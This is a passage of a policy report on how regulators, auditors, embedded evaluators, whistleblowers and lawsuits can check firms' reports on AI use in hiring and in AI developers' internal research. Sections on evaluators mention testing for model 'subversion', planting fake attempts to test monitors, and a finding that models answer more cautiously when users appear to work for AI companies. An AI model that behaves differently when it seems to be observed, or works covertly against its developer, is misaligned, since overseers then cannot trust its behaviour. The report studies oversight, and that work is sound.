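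A regulator could offer employers binding answers in advance on whether the law applies to their use of a tool. An employer would describe its use, and officials would decide within a month. This would take skilled staff. Some employers would understate their use, so the answer should protect an employer only as long as its description is true. The description would also make deliberate evasion easier to identify, because officials could compare it with what the employer's recruiters did.

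Other employers don't know that they use AI. Suppose a recruiter pastes 50 CVs into a chatbot through her personal account and asks for the best five. Her employer hasn't bought a hiring tool, so its list of AI systems is empty, and its managers may sincerely tell a regulator that they don't use AI in hiring. New York City's Department of Buildings was in a similar position with its inspectors.

Surveys of managers can't show how complete a firm's inventory of AI tools is, because managers can't report tools they don't know about. The best evidence comes from government, where federal auditors found AI tools missing even from the IRS's internal list. Private firms' lists probably have similar gaps, though they may be much larger or smaller.

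A firm could estimate how many of its AI tools it has missed by comparing two independent searches. Suppose its purchase records show 60 tools, an anonymous staff survey finds 50, and 30 appear in both. The survey found half of the tools in the purchase records. If it also found half of the tools missing from those records, the firm has about 100 tools, of which 80 are on at least one list and 20 are on neither. The true number is probably higher, because both searches are likely to miss free tools that staff don't want to admit using.

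The law could require firms to make a reasonable search of this kind before they report that they use no AI. Larger firms would find this easier, and searching network records would increase surveillance of staff. Some managers might ban AI tools and treat the ban as proof that nobody uses them, but a ban could drive staff to use AI on their own phones, where the firm has no records. Firms would probably learn more by promising not to punish staff who report their own use, for the same reason that Kaplow and Shavell's model supports leniency for people who come forward.

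## How can outsiders check what a firm reports?

A firm's report can mislead by stating something false or by leaving something out. International nuclear inspectors call these problems of correctness and completeness. Completeness is usually harder to check, since outsiders have to look for AI systems nobody told them about. Outsiders can rely on auditors, resident examiners, employees, lawsuits and indirect evidence, but these sources require very different amounts of access.

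### Auditors that companies hire

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

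In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies may also hire auditors a month before anyone has settled the standards they should apply.

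The auditors will examine whether controls work, but outsiders want to know more than that. An auditor could confirm that a monitoring system stops agents from hacking other computers without asking how much of the company's research those agents do. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight.

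The accord also doesn't define who may act as an auditor or what counts as independence. Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the audit based on random scores under New York City's hiring law supports her point.

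An auditor may hesitate to criticise a developer whose fees it depends on. METR took no payment for assessing Anthropic's research but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. But it also names as an evaluator the consulting firm Accenture, which has a business group that helps clients adopt Claude. A rule about audit fees alone would not cover that kind of interest.

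The advocacy group ARI proposes that developers pay into a fund run by the regulator, which would then pay the auditors. It also proposes rotating auditors and capping the share of revenue that each could earn from one developer. With a cap of 20%, an auditor would need at least five clients. Because ARI's rules would cover only a handful of developers, auditors might need clients in other industries, so ARI proposes adjusting the cap to the size of the market.

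### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes that frontier developers give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. The evaluators would check whether a company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies.

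Outside testers have often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face hack, which arose much earlier in development. Such testing also can't show whether a company's monitoring covers everywhere its staff use a model.

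METR's assessment at Anthropic shows what outsiders can learn with more access. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time from August 12 to October 29, and they discovered the gap between Anthropic's public and private estimates of acceleration. But Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

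Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, but METR had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether important findings depended on the missing material. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can't check the redacted evidence, though they know that it exists and which conclusions rest on it.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will test four claims, including that OpenAI's models have not attempted "subversion" (covertly working against their developer's intentions) during internal use. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recommends trying to verify or falsify specific claims like these. Readers can then see what the auditors tested and what they did not.

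The claim about internal use will be hard to verify because it is a claim that something never happened. If assessors read 3,000 randomly chosen records of agents' work and found no attempted subversion, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than one record in 1,000 contains an attempt. A company with ten million records could still have almost 10,000 that do. The assessors would also have to search for suspicious records and plant fake attempts to see how many the company's monitors catch.

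Apollo's staff can publish what they hear from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, so it will be useful mainly as a lead. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access. For instance, METR's first assessment at OpenAI will cover only one training run, though that run is the company's largest of its kind.

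Critics disagree about how closely evaluators should work with companies. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes the mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he also fears that auditors who have a desk at the company and drink with its staff will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Rotating the auditors would help, but each new team would need time to learn how the company works. If that takes a month, a four-month assignment leaves three months for the assessment.

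Evaluators also can't assume that a model behaves normally when they question it. Krywko reports that Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, found that models adjust their behaviour depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who appeared to work for AI companies. Records of ordinary work may therefore be better evidence of how models behave in internal use than an evaluator's tests.

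### Examiners with legal powers

A company that invites an evaluator in can also ask them to leave. Legislation could take that choice away, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) includes embedded evaluators among its five principles for legislation. Amodei's earlier essay cites bank supervision as a precedent.

Federal examiners work full time on the largest American banks, often in the banks' own offices. In guidance from 2011, regulators told banks to keep an inventory of the models they were using, were developing or had recently retired. These inventories are confidential, but examiners can test them. For example, an examiner could pick a type of loan, ask staff which models help to approve it, and check whether the inventory lists each one. A labour inspector could similarly pick a job advertisement, ask which tools the employer used in hiring for that job,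 and check whether the employer's list includes them.

Access alone doesn't guarantee that examiners will understand what they see. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made by its London office, even though dozens of federal examiners were assigned to the bank. Earlier that year the bank had switched to a new risk model that cut the office's reported risk roughly in half. An AI developer could similarly change how it counts agents' work and report a fall in automation. Whenever a developer changes its method, examiners should ask for figures calculated under both the old and new methods.

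Finding a problem does not mean that the company will fix it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors. The supervisors had found many of the bank's weaknesses but had not forced it to correct them in time.

Nuclear inspection has failed on both correctness and completeness. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, even though the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors based at the site. In Iraq before 1991, international inspectors mainly checked the nuclear material that the country had declared, and missed a secret weapons programme elsewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency later gained wider rights to visit undeclared locations in countries that agree to them. An AI examiner who could inspect only the models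 on a developer's list would likewise miss any that the developer left off.

ARI would create a standing team of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. The government would test models and inspect how companies work. It could find through testing that a model had passed a danger threshold without any response from the company, or learn from an inspection that the company had never run the test. Reports from employees could trigger extra examinations.

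Private auditors would join later, if the government certified that enough qualified ones existed:

| Phase | Who examines whether a developer follows its safety framework |
|---|---|
| 1 | The government |
| 2 | The government and a private auditor that the developer chooses |
| 3 | One private auditor that the developer chooses and another that the government assigns |

The government would still do some examinations itself in every phase, which would help it keep the skills to check the auditors' work. It would also review any large difference between two assessments of the same developer. If each of two auditors missed a serious problem 30% of the time, and their errors were unrelated, both would miss it only 9% of the time. But their errors would probably be related, because both would depend on the same company's staff and records.

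Hiring may be the hardest part. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the team it audits, and these experts could earn far more working for a developer. ARI would give the examiners dedicated funding and special hiring powers.

### Employees who speak up

Employees can report problems that an examiner wouldn't think to ask about. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the companies' joint safety board. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used the model, then confirmed that they had. Without an insider, the public would probably not have known to ask about the tests.

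Journalists also published documents that year showing that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice. The Times reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. Executives had told staff but not the public, who learned of it more than a year later.

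These disclosures were about specific events or documents, which others could confirm. Employees are less reliable on company-wide figures, because an engineer whose team reviews hardly any of its agents' code may not know what other teams do.

California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers when they report concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on the company's response.

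This leaves out many people who could notice a false report on internal use. A contractor who labels agents' work as "reviewed" without reading it would not be covered, nor would an engineer with no safety duties. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, but exaggerating a review rate in a voluntary publication might not be illegal. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who go to a journalist.

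In November 2025 the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports from people who work with model providers. EU protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act started in August 2026. An engineer in San Francisco could use the channel but would probably struggle to enforce that protection against an American employer.

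The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report security weaknesses or failures to respond to substantial and specific dangers, even where no other law forbids the conduct. Employees who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to remove these rights.

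### What a lawsuit can bring out

In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through a process called discovery. Derek Mobley's case against Workday shows how this can identify the companies that use a hiring tool. In May 2025, federal judge Rita Lin allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. In July, she ordered Workday to list the customers that had switched on AI features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought.

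If a vendor gives a court a list of the employers that enabled its AI feature for scoring applicants, that list is much stronger evidence than an employer's own statement. The vendor has technical records of who enabled the feature and can face penalties for misleading the court. The list still doesn't show that the feature caused a particular rejection, because a recruiter may have ignored the score or the employer may have used the feature for only some jobs. To find out, the applicants' lawyers would need the score for each application, when the recruiter opened it, and the time of the decision.

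Workday also told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue. That figure shows how widely employers use the software, but it includes rejections by people who used Workday only to record their decisions.

Discovery is slow and narrow. Judge Lin ordered production of the HiredScore list more than two years after Mobley sued. The list was meant to identify applicants who might join the case, and it omits employers that use only other vendors' tools. Courts often let companies keep such documents confidential, and a settlement can end the process before anyone analyses them.

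### Clues from outside the firm

Researchers and journalists can collect some evidence without the firm's cooperation. It usually supports only a limited inference about internal use.

| Evidence | What it can suggest | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases of computing power | The most computing that a developer could be doing | How much goes to internal agents |
| Energy use at data centres | Whether the chips are running, and roughly how many | Whose work they are doing, and what kind |
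| Job advertisements | Which tools staff use, or which skills a firm is adding | Whether a tool affects decisions |
| Vendors' customer lists | Which employers have bought a product | Which features they switched on |
| Test applications | Whether an employer treats similar applicants differently | Whether software or a person is responsible |

Suppose researchers use power supplies and chip purchases to estimate that a developer runs 500,000 chips, and use its sales to estimate that serving customers takes 300,000 of them. That leaves 200,000 for training and internal use. But if each estimate could be off by 10%, the remainder could be anywhere from 120,000 to 280,000. Researchers could still catch a report that is far off, such as a claim that agents use 400,000 chips, but they couldn't tell how much of the remainder goes to agents doing research and how much to the training runs those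 agents help design.

Hiring software leaves more specific traces. Many employers' application pages have a web address that belongs to Workday, so anyone can see that they use its system. Employers may also advertise for recruiters who have experience with a particular screening tool. Both clues give a regulator good reason to ask the employer about AI, but neither shows that the employer uses AI to rank applicants. Their absence proves even less, because employers can use a vendor's software under their own web address and train recruiters on it after hiring them.

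Outsiders can measure outcomes directly by sending employers test applications. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to more than 100 large American employers. They found that employers contacted applicants with distinctively Black names about two percentage points less often than applicants with distinctively white names. Such a study can reveal discrimination even at employers that don't publish audits or answer questions.

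Researchers could test for screening software by varying a detail in CVs that a person would hardly notice. For example, half of the CVs could say "managed a team" and the other half "team management", the phrase used in the job advertisement. A large difference in responses would suggest that software was matching words. Quick rejections at night, like the one Mobley received, would also suggest automation, though a simple question about work permits could trigger them.

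The main limitation of test applications is the number required. If an employer contacts 30% of one group and 20% of the other, researchers need about 300 applications from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. To detect a difference between 24% and 22%, they need about 7,000 from each. Few employers advertise enough jobs for that, so the method works better for a whole industry than for a single firm. Test applications also waste recruiters' time, which is a reason to use them sparingly.

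### Testing the claim that people review 20% of outputs

An examiner with access to the company's records could test the imaginary AI developer's claim that people review 20% of the 100,000 outputs its agents produce each month. She would first define an output, for example as one code change, one experiment or one written report. After the month ended, she would get the full list of outputs and choose her own samples from it and from other records, so that the company couldn't prepare the files in advance.

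| Question | Records to sample | What would count against the developer's report |
|---|---|---|
| Is the list complete? | 200 outputs from the code repository and the computing cluster's logs | Outputs that are missing from the list |
| Did a person review the output? | 400 outputs marked as reviewed, with login records, viewing times and comments | Approvals within seconds, approvals by an agent using a person's account, or reviews after the output was in use |
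| Did the developer overlook any reviews? | 100 outputs marked as unreviewed | Evidence of real reviews, which would mean that 20% is too low |
| Do people review the most important work? | 200 changes to the training of the next model | A low review rate for these changes |

Suppose 30 of the 200 outputs from the logs are missing from the developer's list. The list then contains about 85% of all outputs, so the true total is about 118,000. Suppose also that 100 of the 400 sampled reviews were approvals given within a few seconds. That leaves about 15,000 real reviews instead of 20,000. If nobody reviewed the missing outputs, and none of the sampled outputs listed as unreviewed had in fact been reviewed, the true review rate is about 13%. Allowing for chance in both samples, it is probably between 11% and 14%, so the developer's figure of 20% is too high.

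Training changes need a separate sample because they may be rare. If they make up 2% of outputs, a random sample of 400 would include only about eight of them. If people had properly reviewed 150 of the 200 training changes in the separate sample, that would be fairly reassuring even with an overall review rate of 13%, whereas a count of only ten would be worrying even if the overall rate were exactly 20%.

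The examiner could also check the average time per review. Six minutes might be enough for a short script but not for a new training method. She could then ask some of the reviewers, without their managers present, to show her how they checked particular outputs.

At 15 minutes a record, checking all 900 would take one person about six weeks. METR's team had roughly 27 person-weeks for its entire assessment at Anthropic, so a small team could check the records every quarter. It would need read access to the repository, the cluster's logs and the login system, but not to the model's weights.

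A developer could try to defeat the test by editing its logs, so the examiner should compare them with records that the research staff don't control, such as the security team's login records. ARI's proposed penalties for failing to keep records would make missing logs a violation in themselves. A tip from an employee would also help. If an engineer reported that a script approves outputs overnight, the examiner could pull every approval between midnight and six and check which reviewers had been at work.

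## What are the objections, and how much should be public?

In December 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California over Assembly Bill 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. The law doesn't cover internal use, but xAI's arguments about trade secrets and free speech would also apply to laws that do. Other critics worry about security, competition, testing and cost. Many of these objections are much weaker against a report that only a regulator reads.

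### Trade secrets

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that companies won't pay to find better training data if they then have to tell their rivals about it. Customers mostly care how well a model performs, so only competitors would benefit. The argument is stronger for internal use, because a rival could learn from a detailed report which experiments AI agents can already run without help.

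In March 2026 federal judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's challenge to the law continues. According to PPC Land (2026), he accepted that datasets could be trade secrets but found xAI's claims too abstract. xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping data, and had not alleged that its own datasets or cleaning methods were unusual. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports the law, says that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

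Oregon's experience shows how many secrets companies may claim. The state requires drug makers to explain large price rises to an agency, which publishes the reports but normally leaves out trade secrets. By May 2020, the companies had claimed 4,865 secrets in 1,112 reports, according to the federal judges Koh and Bea (2025) in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. The drug industry puts the total at more than 10,500 by December 2023. The agency can publish a secret if the public interest requires it, but it has never done so.

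California's SB 53 lets frontier developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security. They must explain each redaction and keep the original text for five years, as PolicyRisk's *California SB 53* notes. The explanation can be vague, so the stored original is the better safeguard. Companies don't need to redact their confidential filings, because the state's public-records law doesn't cover the internal-use summaries or, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out, safety incident reports.

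Under California law, a trade secret must be valuable because others don't know it, and its owner must have tried to keep it secret. Suppose a developer redacts the statement that agents start 70% of its experiments. A regulator could ask:

- Has the company already revealed this in a blog post, a talk or a filing for investors?
- Who has access to the figure, and have they all agreed to keep it confidential?
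- What would a competitor do differently if it knew?
- Would it be enough to publish a range, such as 50% to 75%, or to wait six months?

A regulator could check a random sample of companies' secrecy claims. If an official spent two hours on each of 100 claims from Oregon's 10,500, the work would take five weeks. If 60 failed, probably between 50% and 70% of all the claims were unjustified. The state could then charge companies for claims that fail, since claiming secrecy costs them almost nothing today.

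Drug makers also argued that publishing their secrets would amount to taking their property without compensation. All three judges rejected this challenge to Oregon's law. Judge Bea reasoned that companies couldn't reasonably expect absolute secrecy in a state that had long allowed disclosure in the public interest. AI developers may have a better argument against AB 2013, because it covers models released as early as 2022, before the law existed. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by announcing in advance which facts they will publish.

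### Helping attackers and speeding up a race

A report that describes which actions a company's monitoring system misses would be useful to a hacker or a foreign intelligence service, so public reports should leave those details out. This security objection is weaker for aggregate figures, because an attacker who knows that staff review 20% of agents' outputs still wouldn't know which 20%.

Confidential filing creates a different risk, because it puts records of every developer's weaknesses in one place. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system where the US cybersecurity agency kept chemical plants' security plans, though the agency found no evidence that they had copied any. To reduce this risk, a regulator could read the most sensitive records at the company's offices and take no copies.

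Reports could also encourage companies to race. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of teams competing to develop powerful AI, in which each team could move faster by neglecting safety. In the model, the danger increased as teams learned more about each other's capabilities. Anthropic had a similar concern when it redacted METR's assessment.

But secrecy can also encourage a race, because companies may overestimate their rivals. In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it had only a few. OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily publish figures on their automated research, so it is hard to argue that similar figures in a compulsory report would be much more dangerous.

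Reports can leave out how a company achieved a result. Rivals might still benefit from knowing that the result is possible, which is a reason to delay publication. But delay also has a downside, which grows as research speeds up.

### Discouraging tests

Companies may test less if they have to report what they find. The law professors Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed in a model of product risks that firms may learn more about their products when disclosure is voluntary, because they can withhold bad results.

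Suppose a safety test costs $50,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw. Finding the flaw early would save the company $2 million, so the test is worth $200,000 on average and the company should run it. If the company had to publish any flaw it found, and the publicity would cost it $3 million, the expected cost of publishing would be $300,000 and the company would do better not to test. If it only had to tell a regulator, and doing so would cost $500,000, the expected cost would be $50,000 and the test would still be worthwhile.

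As well as accepting confidential filings and requiring tests, a regulator could protect firms that report their own mistakes. American pilots can report errors to a system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot files a report within ten days. Protection for AI companies would need to be narrower, because otherwise a company could report a dangerous model and keep using it without penalty.

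### Costs for small firms, and too many notices

Audits cost small firms more relative to their size. A $20,000 audit adds $4,000 per hire for an employer that hires five people a year, but $10 for one that hires 2,000. The state frontier laws avoid most of this problem by limiting their internal-use duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. For hiring tools, the vendor could do most of the audit work once for all its customers, as long as large employers still had to report their own results.

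People may also ignore notices about AI if they receive too many, but this objection doesn't apply to filings, which officials read as part of their job. A letter explaining a particular rejection is more likely to get the applicant's attention than a general notice.

### When compulsory disclosure violates the First Amendment

The First Amendment limits the American government's power to silence companies and also its power to make them speak. When a court paused California's law on climate-risk reports, CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, said companies would otherwise have been "forced to engage in speech that can't be undone."

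*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains the three First Amendment tests that courts choose between. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, usually speech related to a transaction, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and require no more than necessary. The most lenient test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, applies to purely factual, uncontroversial disclosures that are reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome.

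The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has decided most of the important recent cases:

| What companies had to disclose | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Social media policies on topics such as hate speech (California) | Strict | Blocked in 2024 |
| Risks that online services pose to children (California) | Strict | Blocked in 2024 |
| Reasons for drug price rises (Oregon) | Intermediate | Upheld in August 2025; the industry has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case |
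| Summaries of AI training data (California's AB 2013) | Intermediate, in a lower court | In force; xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit |
| Companies' own greenhouse gas emissions, including from the energy they buy (California) | Intermediate | In force after a ruling in November 2026 |
| Suppliers' and customers' emissions, and climate-related financial risks (California) | Strict | Blocked in November 2026 |

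In the November climate decision, the court distinguished facts about a company's past emissions from predictions about future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the decision isn't final. A lower court must now decide whether the rules on a company's own emissions can stand without the rules on its suppliers' and customers' emissions.

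By the same reasoning, a state could probably require a developer to report how many of its agents' outputs people reviewed. But an assessment of whether a model might cause a catastrophe is more like a climate-risk report. SB 53's internal-use summaries could therefore be vulnerable, although they cover only assessments the company has already made and go to a government agency.

Judge Koh saw good reasons to treat reports to an agency more leniently than statements to the public, but she didn't have to decide this because Oregon's law passed intermediate scrutiny. Confidentiality alone may not be enough to avoid strict scrutiny, since the Ninth Circuit had applied it to the confidential reports on risks to children.

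A state might also struggle to show that a report on internal use is commercial speech. Bernal reasoned that AB 2013 helps people choose between AI models, but people outside a company can't choose a model it never releases. Hiring notices are probably safer, because a job applicant is considering a transaction with the employer and the notice can be purely factual. Requiring an employer to describe how its vendor trained a tool would be riskier, because the vendor holds those facts, just as suppliers hold the facts about their own emissions.

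Bernal also warned that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning its free-speech claim later. Outside groups filed briefs in the appeal in July 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for a relaxed test for laws that give people accurate information about commercial products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois. The Ninth Circuit's rulings don't bind courts in those two states, but companies there could cite them.

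The Supreme Court could change the tests for the whole country if it takes the Oregon case. In June, the Court asked the federal government for its views on whether to take the case (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

### The unpublished federal criteria

On August 4, 2026, leading AI companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework that lets the government review powerful models for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered or which "trusted partners" would get early access. According to one person familiar with the briefing, the framework didn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of its reported conditions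 for covering a model.

Officials have good reasons to keep some tests secret. A developer could train a model to pass a test it had seen, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities could help an attacker. These reasons don't justify hiding the definition of a covered model. If that definition is secret and a company releases a model without a review, outsiders can't tell whether the company refused a review or the framework didn't cover the model.

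Critics with very different views on regulation objected. The advocacy group ARI, which wants stricter rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Smaller developers feared that customers would prefer models that seemed to have government approval.

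The framework may also limit internal use. Axios reported that a company's employees would have limited access to a model during the review. This limit would be an important safeguard, but outsiders can't check whether it exists or whether companies follow it.

### Confidential reports and secret oversight

The best argument for confidential filing is that companies reveal more when the information won't be made public. Anthropic gave METR a central estimate of how much its research had accelerated, but left that estimate out of its public report. ARI's proposal would keep most filings confidential for similar reasons.

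When reports to a regulator are secret, the public can't tell whether the regulator has acted on them. The 31 unresolved warnings to Silicon Valley Bank were confidential until the bank failed, so depositors couldn't ask why its supervisors hadn't enforced them. Publishing the warnings might have started a run on the bank sooner, but the supervisors could have published the total number of old warnings still open across all large banks.

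An AI regulator could publish which companies filed, which filed late, how many follow-up questions it asked and how many secrecy claims it rejected. An independent auditor with access to the filings could check whether the regulator had missed anything, as New York's Comptroller did for the city's hiring law.

Accredited researchers could also check a regulator's conclusions. Since October 2025, EU rules have let vetted researchers request internal data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society. A similar scheme for AI could let researchers study records in a secure room and publish their findings.

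| Who has access | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Compare firms, notice missing reports, complain, press for new laws | Check figures against a firm's records |
| Only the regulator | Check records, demand changes, impose fines | Show outsiders that it did these things well |
| Accredited researchers | Find patterns across firms, test the regulator's conclusions | Publish raw records or force a firm to change |

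Most facts could go to all three groups at different levels of detail. Suppose agents made 3,000 changes last quarter to how a developer trains its next model, and people reviewed 1,200 of them. Suppose also that an employer's software rejected 7,000 of 10,000 job applicants before anyone opened their applications.

| Who has access | Changes to training | Rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| The public | "About 40% reviewed", published three months later | The exact totals, the tool's name, and rejection rates by sex and race |
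| The regulator | Every change, with its reviewer and the time spent | Every application, with its score and outcome |
| Accredited researchers | Records of reviews, without the technical content | Applications and outcomes, without names |

The public would learn from the rounded figure that most of these changes went unreviewed, but rivals would not learn what the changes were. An industry average would reveal less and might not protect the companies much better. If only two developers reported, each could work out the other's figure from the average and its own.

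Competitors would learn little from the hiring figures, so the case for keeping them secret is weaker. The main concern is the applicants' privacy. If only one Pacific Islander applied for a job, publishing the rejection rate for Pacific Islanders would reveal whether that person was rejected.
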